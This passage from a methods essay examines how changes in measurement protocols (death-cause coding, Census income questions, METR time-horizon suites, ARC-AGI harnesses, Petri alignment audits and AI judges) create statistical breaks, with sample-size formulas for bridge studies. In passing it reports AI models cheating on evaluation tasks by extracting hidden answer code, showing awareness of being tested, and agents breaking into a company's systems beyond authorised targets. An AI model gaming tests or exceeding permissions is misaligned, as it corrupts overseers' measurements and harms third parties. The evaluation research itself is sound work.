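On a like-for-like basis, the rate therefore fell from 24.2 to 23.5 per 100,000, or by 2.9%. Of the total fall of 11.1, the break effect accounts for 10.4 and the real change for 0.7. Uncertainty in the ratio hardly matters here, since it alone gives the adjusted rate a standard error of only about 0.06.

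This calculation applies a ratio from the deaths of 1996 to the deaths of 1998. For Alzheimer's disease, that would have been a mistake. Nearly all the additional deaths came from the presenile dementia category, which was growing quickly:

| Deaths under the old rules | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,725 |
| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 15,672 |

Adding the two categories approximates the count under the new rules. For 1998 the total is 38,397, which gives a ratio of 1.69, and Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. An analyst who used the 1996 ratio of 1.55 would have put the 1998 figure at about 35,300. The shortfall of about 3,100 deaths would have looked like a real increase of nearly 9% the following year. The 1998 ratio is about 19 standard errors from the 1996 estimate. The small standard error was correct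 for 1996 but did not account for how fast the ratio would change.

A ratio calculated for the whole population can also be wrong for a subgroup. The rules are nearly the same for everyone, but groups differ in their mix of conditions, as the towns in the crime example did. The CDC, the US health agency, therefore warns that the ratios may not be appropriate for figures by age, race or sex. Infants are an extreme case because some of the rules for them differ. The new rules raise the number of deaths attributed to stroke and related conditions by 6% for the whole population but cut it from 163 to 77 for infants, mainly because one kind of brain damage in newborns moved to another chapter of the classification.

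The ratios also depend on how NCHS applied the rules. The first ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.85, because the tenth revision required the certificate to state that the vehicle had a motor. The US then decided that an accident on a highway or road was enough, which changed the ratio to 0.98. Some of the apparent fall in deaths from tuberculosis and viral hepatitis came from errors in the coding software. Double coding is a good way to find such problems, but every correction changes the ratio, so users need to know which version of the rules and software a ratio reflects.

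### New questions about income

Double coding worked for causes of death because doctors had already supplied the information that the new rules needed. The Census Bureau had a harder problem when it changed both the questions and the processing in its main survey of household income, an annual supplement to the US labour force survey. The supplement asks people between February and April about their income in the previous calendar year, and it is the source of the official poverty rate.

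Earlier research had found that people left out a lot of income, especially from retirement accounts and investments. In the old interview, each "yes" to a type of income led straight to a question about the amount, so people could learn to say "no" to save time. The new questionnaire first lists every source of income except earnings and then asks for the amounts. It also asks about withdrawals from retirement accounts, and offers ranges to people who cannot or will not give an exact amount. It now asks every household about welfare benefits, instead of only those with a family income below $75,000.

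In 2014 the Census Bureau tested the new questions with a split sample. About 30,000 of 98,000 addresses received the new questions and 68,000 the old ones (Semega and Welniak 2015, *The Effects of the Changes to the Current Population Survey*). Interviewers trained in both versions and did not know which one a household would get until the interview began. The split was not completely random, because all households in their first month in the sample received the old questions. Weighting both groups to the national population may not remove the effect of rotation group bias on the comparison.

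The new questions gave a median household income of $53,514 for 2013, 3.0% above the $51,939 from the old ones. Under the new questions, more than five times as many people reported income from retirement accounts, and total interest income more than doubled. Earnings for men and for women who worked full time all year did not differ significantly between the two sets of questions, as expected, since the main questions on earnings had not changed.

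*Redesign of the Income Questions in the Current Population Survey*, an outside analysis from the research organisation Mathematica, found that the new questions increased the share of households reporting incomes above five times the poverty level but did not reduce household poverty.

Some of the differences probably come from the two samples rather than the questions. Rothbaum (2019), in *Processing Changes to Income in the CPS ASEC*, reports that total farm self-employment income was 42% lower in the group with the new questionnaire, although the main earnings questions were the same. He also cites an analysis by Mitchell and Renwick, who found more child poverty in that group but also more children in families headed by women.

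### The same answers through two systems

In 2014 the Census Bureau had no processing system for the new answers, so it recoded them to fit the old system and discarded what did not fit, including the ranges. This compromise meant that both halves of the sample went through the same processing, so the comparison measured the effect of asking different questions.

The new processing system, ready in 2019, mainly changed imputation, which fills in a missing answer with one from a similar respondent. For Social Security income, for example, the old system judged similarity by seven characteristics and the new one uses fourteen. The new system also uses the ranges, which Rothbaum found helped to fill in half of the amounts that were missing because someone had skipped a single question. From 2015 the survey had let partners record whether they were a same-sex or opposite-sex couple (Edwards and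 Creamer 2019, *Updating the Current Population Survey Processing System and Bridging Differences*), but the new system was the first to take account of same-sex married couples.

To measure the effect of these changes, the Census Bureau ran the 2018 survey's answers, from about 68,000 households, through both the old and new systems. It calls the new system's output a bridge file. The published poverty rate for 2017 was 12.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2017*, and the new processing did not change it significantly. But a Census Bureau presentation, *Improvements to the Current Population*, reports that the rate rose for Black people and for people aged 65 or over, and fell for other groups, including non-Hispanic white people.

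The presentation also describes files that mix the two systems. One combines the new treatment of family relationships with the old treatment of personal income, and another does the reverse, so analysts can see which change moved a figure. Once the answers are stored, adding more combinations takes little extra work. The files contain the same households, but the comparison isn't perfect because their weights and some other imputed characteristics also differ.

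### Separating asking from processing

Together, the split sample and the bridge file cover three of the four possible combinations.

| | Old processing | New processing |
|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 68,000 addresses in 2014 | none |
| New questions | 30,000 addresses in 2014, then the full sample | bridge file for the 2018 survey |

Moving down the first column gives the effect of asking, and moving across the bottom row gives the effect of processing:

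total break = (new questions, old processing − old questions, old processing) + (new questions, new processing − new questions, old processing)

Adding the two effects cancels the middle combination and leaves the difference between the complete new method and the complete old one. The split sample measured income in 2013 and the bridge file measured income in 2017, so the sum assumes that each effect stays the same over time.

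The division between the two effects also depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a woman doesn't know exactly how much interest she earned but says it was between $1,000 and $3,000. The old processing ignores this range and fills in an amount as if she had said nothing. The new processing fills in an amount within the range. The improvement needs both the new question and the new processing, but this scheme counts all of it as an effect of processing. Filling the empty cell would not solve this, because the old questionnaire never collected the ranges.

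Users can link the estimates into a consistent series. The Census Bureau's *Comparison Guidance* (2015) explains that maintaining the series requires two estimates for 2013, one from each set of questions. The Bureau's *CPS ASEC Redesign and Processing Changes* (2019) announced that the reports on 2018 would compare it with 2017 figures from the new system. Users can therefore use the old questions up to 2013, the new questions with the old processing from 2013 to 2017, and the new processing from 2017 on. The 2013 link is the weakest, because the estimate with the new questions uses only the 30,000 addresses.

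### What stored records cannot show

Reprocessing needs no new interviews and gives precise results, but it can only use the information in the records. The old questionnaire did not ask specifically about retirement accounts, so no new processing system could have produced the large increase in reported retirement income from the old answers. If the Census Bureau had only reprocessed the stored answers, it would have found that the redesign left the overall poverty rate about the same, and missed the 3% increase in median income from the new questions.

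Recoding death certificates from 1996 shows the effect of the new rules only on what doctors wrote that year. The effect grew as doctors entered dementia of the Alzheimer's type more often, and nobody could have predicted from the 1996 certificates how much it would grow. Rescoring stored audit transcripts with a new judge has the same limit.

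## What happened when AI evaluations changed their methods

Several organisations have changed how they evaluate AI models and have tested some models under both the old and new methods. The best-documented cases concern capability, which is what a model can do. Alignment audits, which assess what a model tends to do, have also changed, but their developers have published much less about how the changes affected scores.

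### METR's new suite of tasks

The research nonprofit METR (2026) measures capability by the length of software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR moved from its original suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving about 100 unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

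METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one under the old suite. Its announcement lists the old and new estimates for seven of those 14. The table shows them in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 1.55 |
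| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | 1.07 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 0.65 |

The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96, but this average describes none of the models well, because increases and decreases under the new suite offset each other. The horizons of the five more recent models rose by 23% on average, while those of the two GPT-4 versions fell by nearly half. GPT-4o's horizon, which METR reports separately, also fell, from 9.2 minutes to about 5. Multiplying GPT-5's old result by the average ratio gives 133 minutes, but METR measured 214.

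The between-model spread (the standard deviation of the break effect across models) is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical model's ratio differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only seven models, and the data are compatible with a true spread of anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0. Some of the spread is also noise, because a model does not succeed on exactly the same tasks on every attempt.

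The new suite made progress look faster because it lowered the horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. Multiplying every horizon by the same number would have left the estimated rate of progress unchanged. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the horizon no longer measures quite the same thing.

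For the whole period since 2019, METR found the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons in both trends. If the new tasks would have lowered those models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, a trend based entirely on the new suite would have a shorter doubling time.

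METR also points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals (GPT-4 1106 is an exception). This does not rule out a large break, because the intervals allow for the error from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in the new suite were already in the old one. This overlap makes the difference between the two results more precise than the separate intervals suggest, as it did for the deaths that US statisticians coded twice.

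### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran three models on all four combinations of tasks and software, which the Census Bureau could not do with its old and new income questions. The table gives the time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
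| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect shortened o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones lengthened it by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. As with the income questions, the size of each effect depends on which change comes first.

METR ran two more models on the old tasks with both kinds of software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly, and both did better under Vivaria. METR suspects these two models are somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools around them. The other differences may well be noise.

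In these results, the software's effect on the old tasks has a spread of 0.27 across the five models. If all of that were noise, and the comparison of suites contained the same amount, removing it from the earlier spread of 0.45 would leave √(0.45² − 0.27²), or about 0.36, due to the tasks. A typical model would still differ from the average by a factor of 1.4, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the new suite affected models so differently.

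For some of its comparisons, METR ran o1-preview and one version of the original GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, because OpenAI was about to retire both models.

### A correction with uneven effects

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve that it fits to each model's results. For a task of length *t*, the curve gives the probability of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

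where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that the old fitting procedure penalised large values of *β*, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

The direction of the error depends on whether a model mostly passes or mostly fails the tasks in the suite. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 16 hours if *β* is 1, but 18.7 hours if *β* is 0.9, which gives a flatter curve. For a weak model that completes 20% of four-minute tasks, the same change in *β* shortens the horizon from 60 seconds to about 51. The error therefore exaggerated the difference between weak and strong models.

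METR could refit the curves to stored results without rerunning any tasks, so the effect was easy to measure for every model. The refitting still did not produce one factor that works for all of them.

In the same note, METR tests the effect of leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done exceptionally well on a few public tasks that involve optimising AI code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. If METR had tested only earlier models, it would not have learned that removing these tasks could have such a large effect.

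*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it measures new models, shows the old and new suites in separate views and lists the March correction in a dated log. But the corrected series is still called Time Horizon 1.1, so a reader who compares a figure from the January announcement with one from the current page could think that both come from the same method.

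### One model with two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Like METR's suite, it measures capability.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These two scores were obtained at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model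 thinks before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Even for a single model, the effect of the harness ranges from 36 to 81 points. Most of this variation comes from scores under the Standard harness, because nearly all the other scores are close to the maximum.

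OpenAI had made a similar comparison in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting off the oldest messages. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

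No simple adjustment for the change of harness would fit both models. At maximum effort, the change added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's, which multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 and Astra's by 1.6. The odds, which analysts often use to allow for a ceiling at 100%, rose about 4-fold for Sol and 42-fold for Astra. Some of this mismatch could come from the games, since ARC Prize tested Astra on a less public set, or from differences between OpenAI's harness and ARC Prize's.

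The choice of harness affected how people understood the new model, Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9% spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement is therefore 54.9 points, and the other 37.2 points of the apparent gain come from the harness and the effort setting.

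The comparison does not settle which harness is better. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people use in its products, while ARC Prize wants one minimal interface that treats all developers alike. ARC Prize has decided to publish both results from now on, clearly labelled. This amounts to a permanent parallel run, which will let users see whether the harness's effect changes with later models.

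### Three scores for the same attempts

Changing the scoring rule can matter as much as changing the harness. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

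METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, although all three come from the same set of attempts by the model. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide.

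All three rules would give the same horizon for a model that never cheats. An evaluator who tested a new rule on such a model would conclude that the rule made no difference, which would be badly wrong for Sol. The horizon measures capability, but the size of the break effect here depends on how much the model tends to cheat, which is a matter of alignment.

An alignment audit could have a similar problem with runs in which the target model writes that it is being tested. An auditor might keep these runs, drop them or count them separately. The choice could change the result considerably, but only if the model does this often.

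### Documented changes to an alignment audit

Petri, the open-source audit tool, has had three main versions. Anthropic published scores for a range of models with each of the first two, and changed almost every part of the protocol between them. The table compares how Anthropic produced the scores in October 2025 and January 2026.

| | Petri 1.0 | Petri 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 111 | 181, including 70 new ones |
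| Auditor models | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 |
| Judges | the same five models | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 |
| Realism filter | none | yes |
| Transcripts per target model | 555 | 362 |
| Scores per target model | 2,775 | 1,086 |

The two versions have no auditor model or judge in common, but Anthropic retested some older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Its January results can therefore be used to compare those models fairly with newer ones.

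Anthropic also measured the effect of two of the changes, rewriting existing scenarios to make them more believable and adding the realism filter. It ran 10 target models with neither change, with each one alone and with both. For Claude models, test awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios, 37.2% with the filter and 47.3% with both. If the two effects were independent, they would combine to about 51%, so they overlap only slightly.

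This is the closest thing to a bridge study among Petri's public releases. Drastic unrequested actions became less common in several models. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the more realistic scenarios presented the opportunity for such an action later and surrounded it with ordinary material, so some models missed it. Someone who compared only the scores from before and after could have concluded that the models had become more restrained.

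The measured drop in test awareness may not fully carry over to later models. Anthropic improved the scenarios by repeatedly checking whether models said they were being tested. If it used the same models for the final comparison, the effect on other models could be smaller. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduce unstated awareness.

The comparison does not show how replacing the auditor models and judges affected the scores, because all four versions used the new ones. It also excludes the 70 new scenarios, which make up 39% of the total and could easily change the average. Suppose the 111 older scenarios give a mean score of 0.10 for some behaviour, and the new ones, which mostly test for something else, give 0.02. The overall mean falls to 0.069, a drop of 31%, even though the target model's behaviour has not changed.

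Anthropic released the third version when it handed Petri to Meridian Labs. The new version separates the auditor model and the target into components that users can change independently. The announcement doesn't include scores for the same models under both versions 2 and 3. Some default settings also differ from those used for the published results. According to Meridian Labs, the realism filter is now off unless the user turns it on, whereas Anthropic used it for the version 2 scores. Users can compare the versions themselves because Meridian Labs keeps version 2 available to install, but they would also need access to the auditor models and judges that Anthropic used.

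Other comparisons test a change to just one part of a protocol. In a study from its fellowship programme, Anthropic gave the auditor model real system prompts, tool definitions and code instead of asking it to invent them. In audits that look for cheating on tasks, this raised the average win rate for realism from 4.6% to 32.8% and did not significantly change how often models cheated. This is encouraging, but as with robbery in the 1992 crime survey, the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no break.

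OpenAI has re-run an older model on a new alignment test. In July 2026 a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models took the same test, so the difference is not due to a change in method. But a test modelled on a recent failure may be especially hard for models from around that time, and the improvement might not be as large for other kinds of unwanted behaviour.

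The next table brings these cases together, with METR's change of suite for comparison.

| Change | Older models tested again | Old and new methods used on the same models | Published break effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, new suite (capability) | 14 of 33 | yes | yes, for individual models |
| Petri 1.0 to 2.0 (alignment) | some | only for rewritten scenarios and the filter | partial |
| Petri 2.0 to 3.0 (alignment) | none in the announcement | none in the announcement | none in the announcement |
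| Real resources for the auditor model (alignment) | not applicable | yes | yes, for realism and cheating |
| OpenAI's new test (alignment) | GPT-5.6 Sol | no earlier version to compare | not applicable |

No full bridge study of an alignment audit seems to be public. Such a study would run the complete old and new protocols on the same target models and publish the difference for each behaviour. Developers may have run such a study internally or reported parts of one in a system card, the document they publish about a new model's safety and abilities.

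Claims that two audits agree can also be hard to check. When Anthropic released Petri, it wrote that the tool could approximately recreate the results of an earlier joint exercise with OpenAI, but it did not say how closely the results matched. The first public version also lacked the realism filter that Anthropic had used in its own assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so scores from that version are not directly comparable with scores from the assessment.

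### Different judges on identical transcripts

The effect of changing the judge is better documented. For the first version of Petri, Anthropic had each of its five judges score every transcript from 14 target models. The judges scored the same transcripts, so any difference in their scores must come from the scoring, as with the recoded death certificates.

One judge, o4-mini, consistently found less misaligned behaviour than the others. It tended to give scores of either 1 or 10, and Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge. As a judge, GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other targets. Anthropic treats this as slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family.

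Such a bias would make an overall adjustment misleading. Suppose a developer replaced a Claude judge with GPT-5 and measured the break only on Claude models. It might find almost no difference and conclude that old and new scores were comparable. An OpenAI model would then appear to have improved even though only the judge had changed.

Anthropic reports how closely the judges' scores correlate, but a high correlation does not rule out a break. If one judge scored every item two points higher than the original judge, their scores would correlate perfectly, but the average would rise by two points. The mean difference between the judges' scores for each target model is more useful for a bridge study.

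Individual judges are also inconsistent. In preliminary experiments, scoring the same transcripts twice with the same judge gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. At 0.8, about a fifth of the variance in scores comes from the judge's inconsistency. Two judges with the same standards would then have a correlation of only about 0.8, so a correlation slightly below 1 does not by itself show that they apply different standards.

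Having the judges score the same transcripts removes the other four fifths of the variance from the comparison, if the judges agree apart from random noise. If each judge scored a separate set, an analyst would need five times as many transcripts to estimate the difference equally well. Where judges disagree about particular transcripts by more than random noise, using the same set removes less of the variance.

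Anthropic could have linked part of its two sets of published results in this way. The 14 target models had 555 transcripts each, or 7,770 in total. Scoring them with the three new judges would have taken 23,310 scores, compared with the 38,850 that Anthropic collected the first time. This would have shown how the new judges changed the scores for the old conversations.

The effect of a new auditor model is harder to predict, and rescoring cannot measure it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, confused itself with the target in about 10% of its audits. In earlier experiments with different auditor instructions, o4-mini brought out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditor models, but it did not do so in the published version. The effect of a new auditor can therefore depend on its instructions, so a developer that changes both would need to test them together.

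### What re-running older models leaves out

Evaluators usually deal with a new protocol by running some older models on it and publishing a new table. Because all the models in the table were tested the same way, readers can compare them fairly without knowing the break effect. This may be enough for someone choosing between current models.

The new table connects to earlier results only if it also includes the old scores. In the earlier example, a model showed unwanted behaviour in 4% of runs under the old protocol and 7% under the new one, and its successor showed it in 6% under the new one. Suppose the developer had promised under the old protocol not to release any model above 5%. The new table correctly shows an improvement, but readers cannot tell from it whether the successor would have met the old limit. Printing the old 4% beside the 7% would at least show that the new protocol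 gives higher rates. METR printed old and new figures together for its time horizons, so readers could see that the change affected GPT-4 and GPT-5 in opposite directions.

A reader can sometimes link the old and new results through an older model that appears in both tables. For Petri, the reader could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores from October 2025 and January 2026. The difference would combine the effects of new scenarios, auditor models, judges and the filter. It would also reflect any change Google made to the model in between, so the reader would need to check that both audits used the same version and settings.

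A model that nobody reruns has no direct link between the old method and the new one. METR left out 19 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed substantial changes to the software around them. An analyst could estimate their new scores from the models that METR tested twice, but the ratios of new to old scores ranged from 0.42 to 1.55, and the oldest missing models were weaker than any of those seven.

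## How many models, scenarios and runs a bridge study needs

In a household survey, each household normally answers under one method. An agency can make a bridge study more precise by interviewing more households, drawn at random from the whole country. An AI developer can run the same model thousands of times under both the old and the new protocol, but it may have only four or eight models. Those models are not a random sample of any larger group, and especially not of the models it will build next year.

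An audit bridge therefore has three sample sizes: runs, scenarios and models. A large sample of one does not make up for a small sample of another. Unless a source is named, the sample sizes and intervals below are original calculations from standard formulas, and nobody has yet checked them against a real bridge study of an alignment audit.

### Runs for a single model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new protocol changes the rate of unwanted behaviour that it finds in one stored model. It tests at the 5% significance level, so it has a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no break. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a break of a given size if there is one. If all runs are independent, the number of runs under each protocol is

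*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates under the old and new protocols. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 5% and 6%, the square bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0564 = 0.1039. Dividing by 0.01² gives 1,039, and multiplying by 2.8², or about 7.85, gives roughly 8,150 runs.

| Rate under old and new protocol | Independent runs per protocol | With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3 |
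|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 | 30,200 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | 5,430 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% | 78,400 | 290,000 |

The last column adjusts for similarity between runs of the same scenario, as explained below. The new protocol raises the rate by half in both the second and third rows, but detecting the change takes more than 50 times as many runs for the rare behaviour. Detecting the 3-point break in the earlier example, from 4% to 7%, would take about 900 independent runs per protocol.

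*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses an approximation of this kind to calculate sample sizes. It also corrects for making many comparisons. For all 38 of Petri's dimensions, the strictest correction divides the 5% significance level by 38, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

Ten runs of one scenario usually contain less information than single runs of ten scenarios, because some scenarios bring out the behaviour much more often than others. The usual correction is the design effect:

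design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, which is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the developer needs 3.7 times as many runs as the simple formula gives. To detect a change from 5% to 7.5%, the developer needs about 5,430 runs per protocol, spread over 543 scenarios.

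Measured correlations vary a lot. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models 64 times on each question in two tests that call for research and reasoning. On one, GAIA, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, reports values from near zero to 0.31, depending on the measure and the model. The values for task completion were between 0.27 and 0.31.

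*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, gives another example. One of its datasets has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the similarity between translations of the same problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which is equivalent to a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of 0.28 between translations. The same kind of adjustment tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

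These are all tests of capability, so 0.3 is only a guess for an alignment audit. The correlation may be lower in ordinary Petri, where repeats of a scenario can differ a lot, and higher if the auditor model has a detailed plan. A new protocol can therefore change both the score and the number of runs a developer needs.

Even a small correlation among observations on the same item matters if there are enough repeats. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, had 8,387 observations on 63 items and a correlation of only 0.066. It calculates that those observations were worth about 870 independent ones.

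### More scenarios or more runs

For a fixed total of *B* runs spread evenly over *n* scenarios, Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average as

variance = (variance between scenarios)/*n* + (variance within scenarios)/*B*

Only the first term depends on how the developer divides up the runs, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The best plan is to use as many scenarios as possible and repeat them only after all of them have been used. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. The example assumes a correlation of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but with a correlation of 0.3 the reduction would still be 61%.

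Researchers can easily plan the wrong sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compares two ways of giving AI models feedback on code, using 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The original power calculation treated pairs of results as independent and did not account for the number of tasks. The design effects turned out to be between 2.4 and 12.4. At 12.4, the 468 pairs for a model carry about as much information as 38 independent pairs, only slightly more than the number of tasks.

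The supply of suitable scenarios limits audits. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) excluded 32 of Petri 2.0's 181 scenarios as unsuitable for its experiments, then used a random 50 of the remaining 149 to save money. Only 12 scenarios suited its tests with a coding agent well, so the researchers added 12 rephrased versions. Rephrasing makes the results less dependent on exact wording, but a scenario and its paraphrase are not independent.

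### Are the scenarios a sample?

The factor of 3.7 applies only if the scenarios represent a wider set. Miller makes this assumption by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The assumption suits a developer who wants to make claims about deception in general.

Other developers may define their published figure as the average over a fixed set of 150 scenarios that they plan to use in every audit. The choice of scenarios then adds no sampling error, leaving only the variation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.3, this is 70% of the total variance, so these developers need 0.7 times as many runs as the simple formula gives, instead of 3.7 times as many. To detect a change from 5% to 7.5%, they need about 1,030 runs per protocol, which they can reach by repeating the same scenarios.

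In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) take the narrower view with SimpleAudit, their tool for comparing the safety of models. They treat the set of scenarios as part of the instrument, along with the auditor model, the judge and the settings, so changing any of these creates a new instrument. The rule is sensible for a bridge study too, provided nobody later presents the result as true of scenarios in general.

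Scores can still vary a lot between runs when the scenarios are fixed. Gautam and colleagues put each model through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times. For models that had not been altered to stop refusing harmful requests, the score from one pass was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-pass average, on a scale from 0 to 100. With nine passes the gap was 0.9 points, and the researchers conclude that ten passes are enough.

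The 0.9 understates the error, because the nine passes also make up nine tenths of the reference average. If 8.3 is a fair measure of how much single passes vary, a ten-pass average will typically be about 2.8 points from the long-run score on those eight scenarios. The difference between two such averages will typically be off by about 3.9 points, which is precise enough to detect a break of 15 points but not one of 5.

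Some of this noise comes from the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and about 45% of the variance in their scores came from the judges' own inconsistency. Stronger judges may be more consistent. Scoring each transcript twice and averaging the scores would reduce this noise, and it probably costs less than running another 30-turn conversation.

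### What shared scenarios gain

If both protocols use the same scenarios, the developer can compare the results scenario by scenario, and the variation that the two sets of results share cancels, as it did for the death records coded twice. Miller gives a formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two protocols and one model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₂²/*K*) / *δ*²

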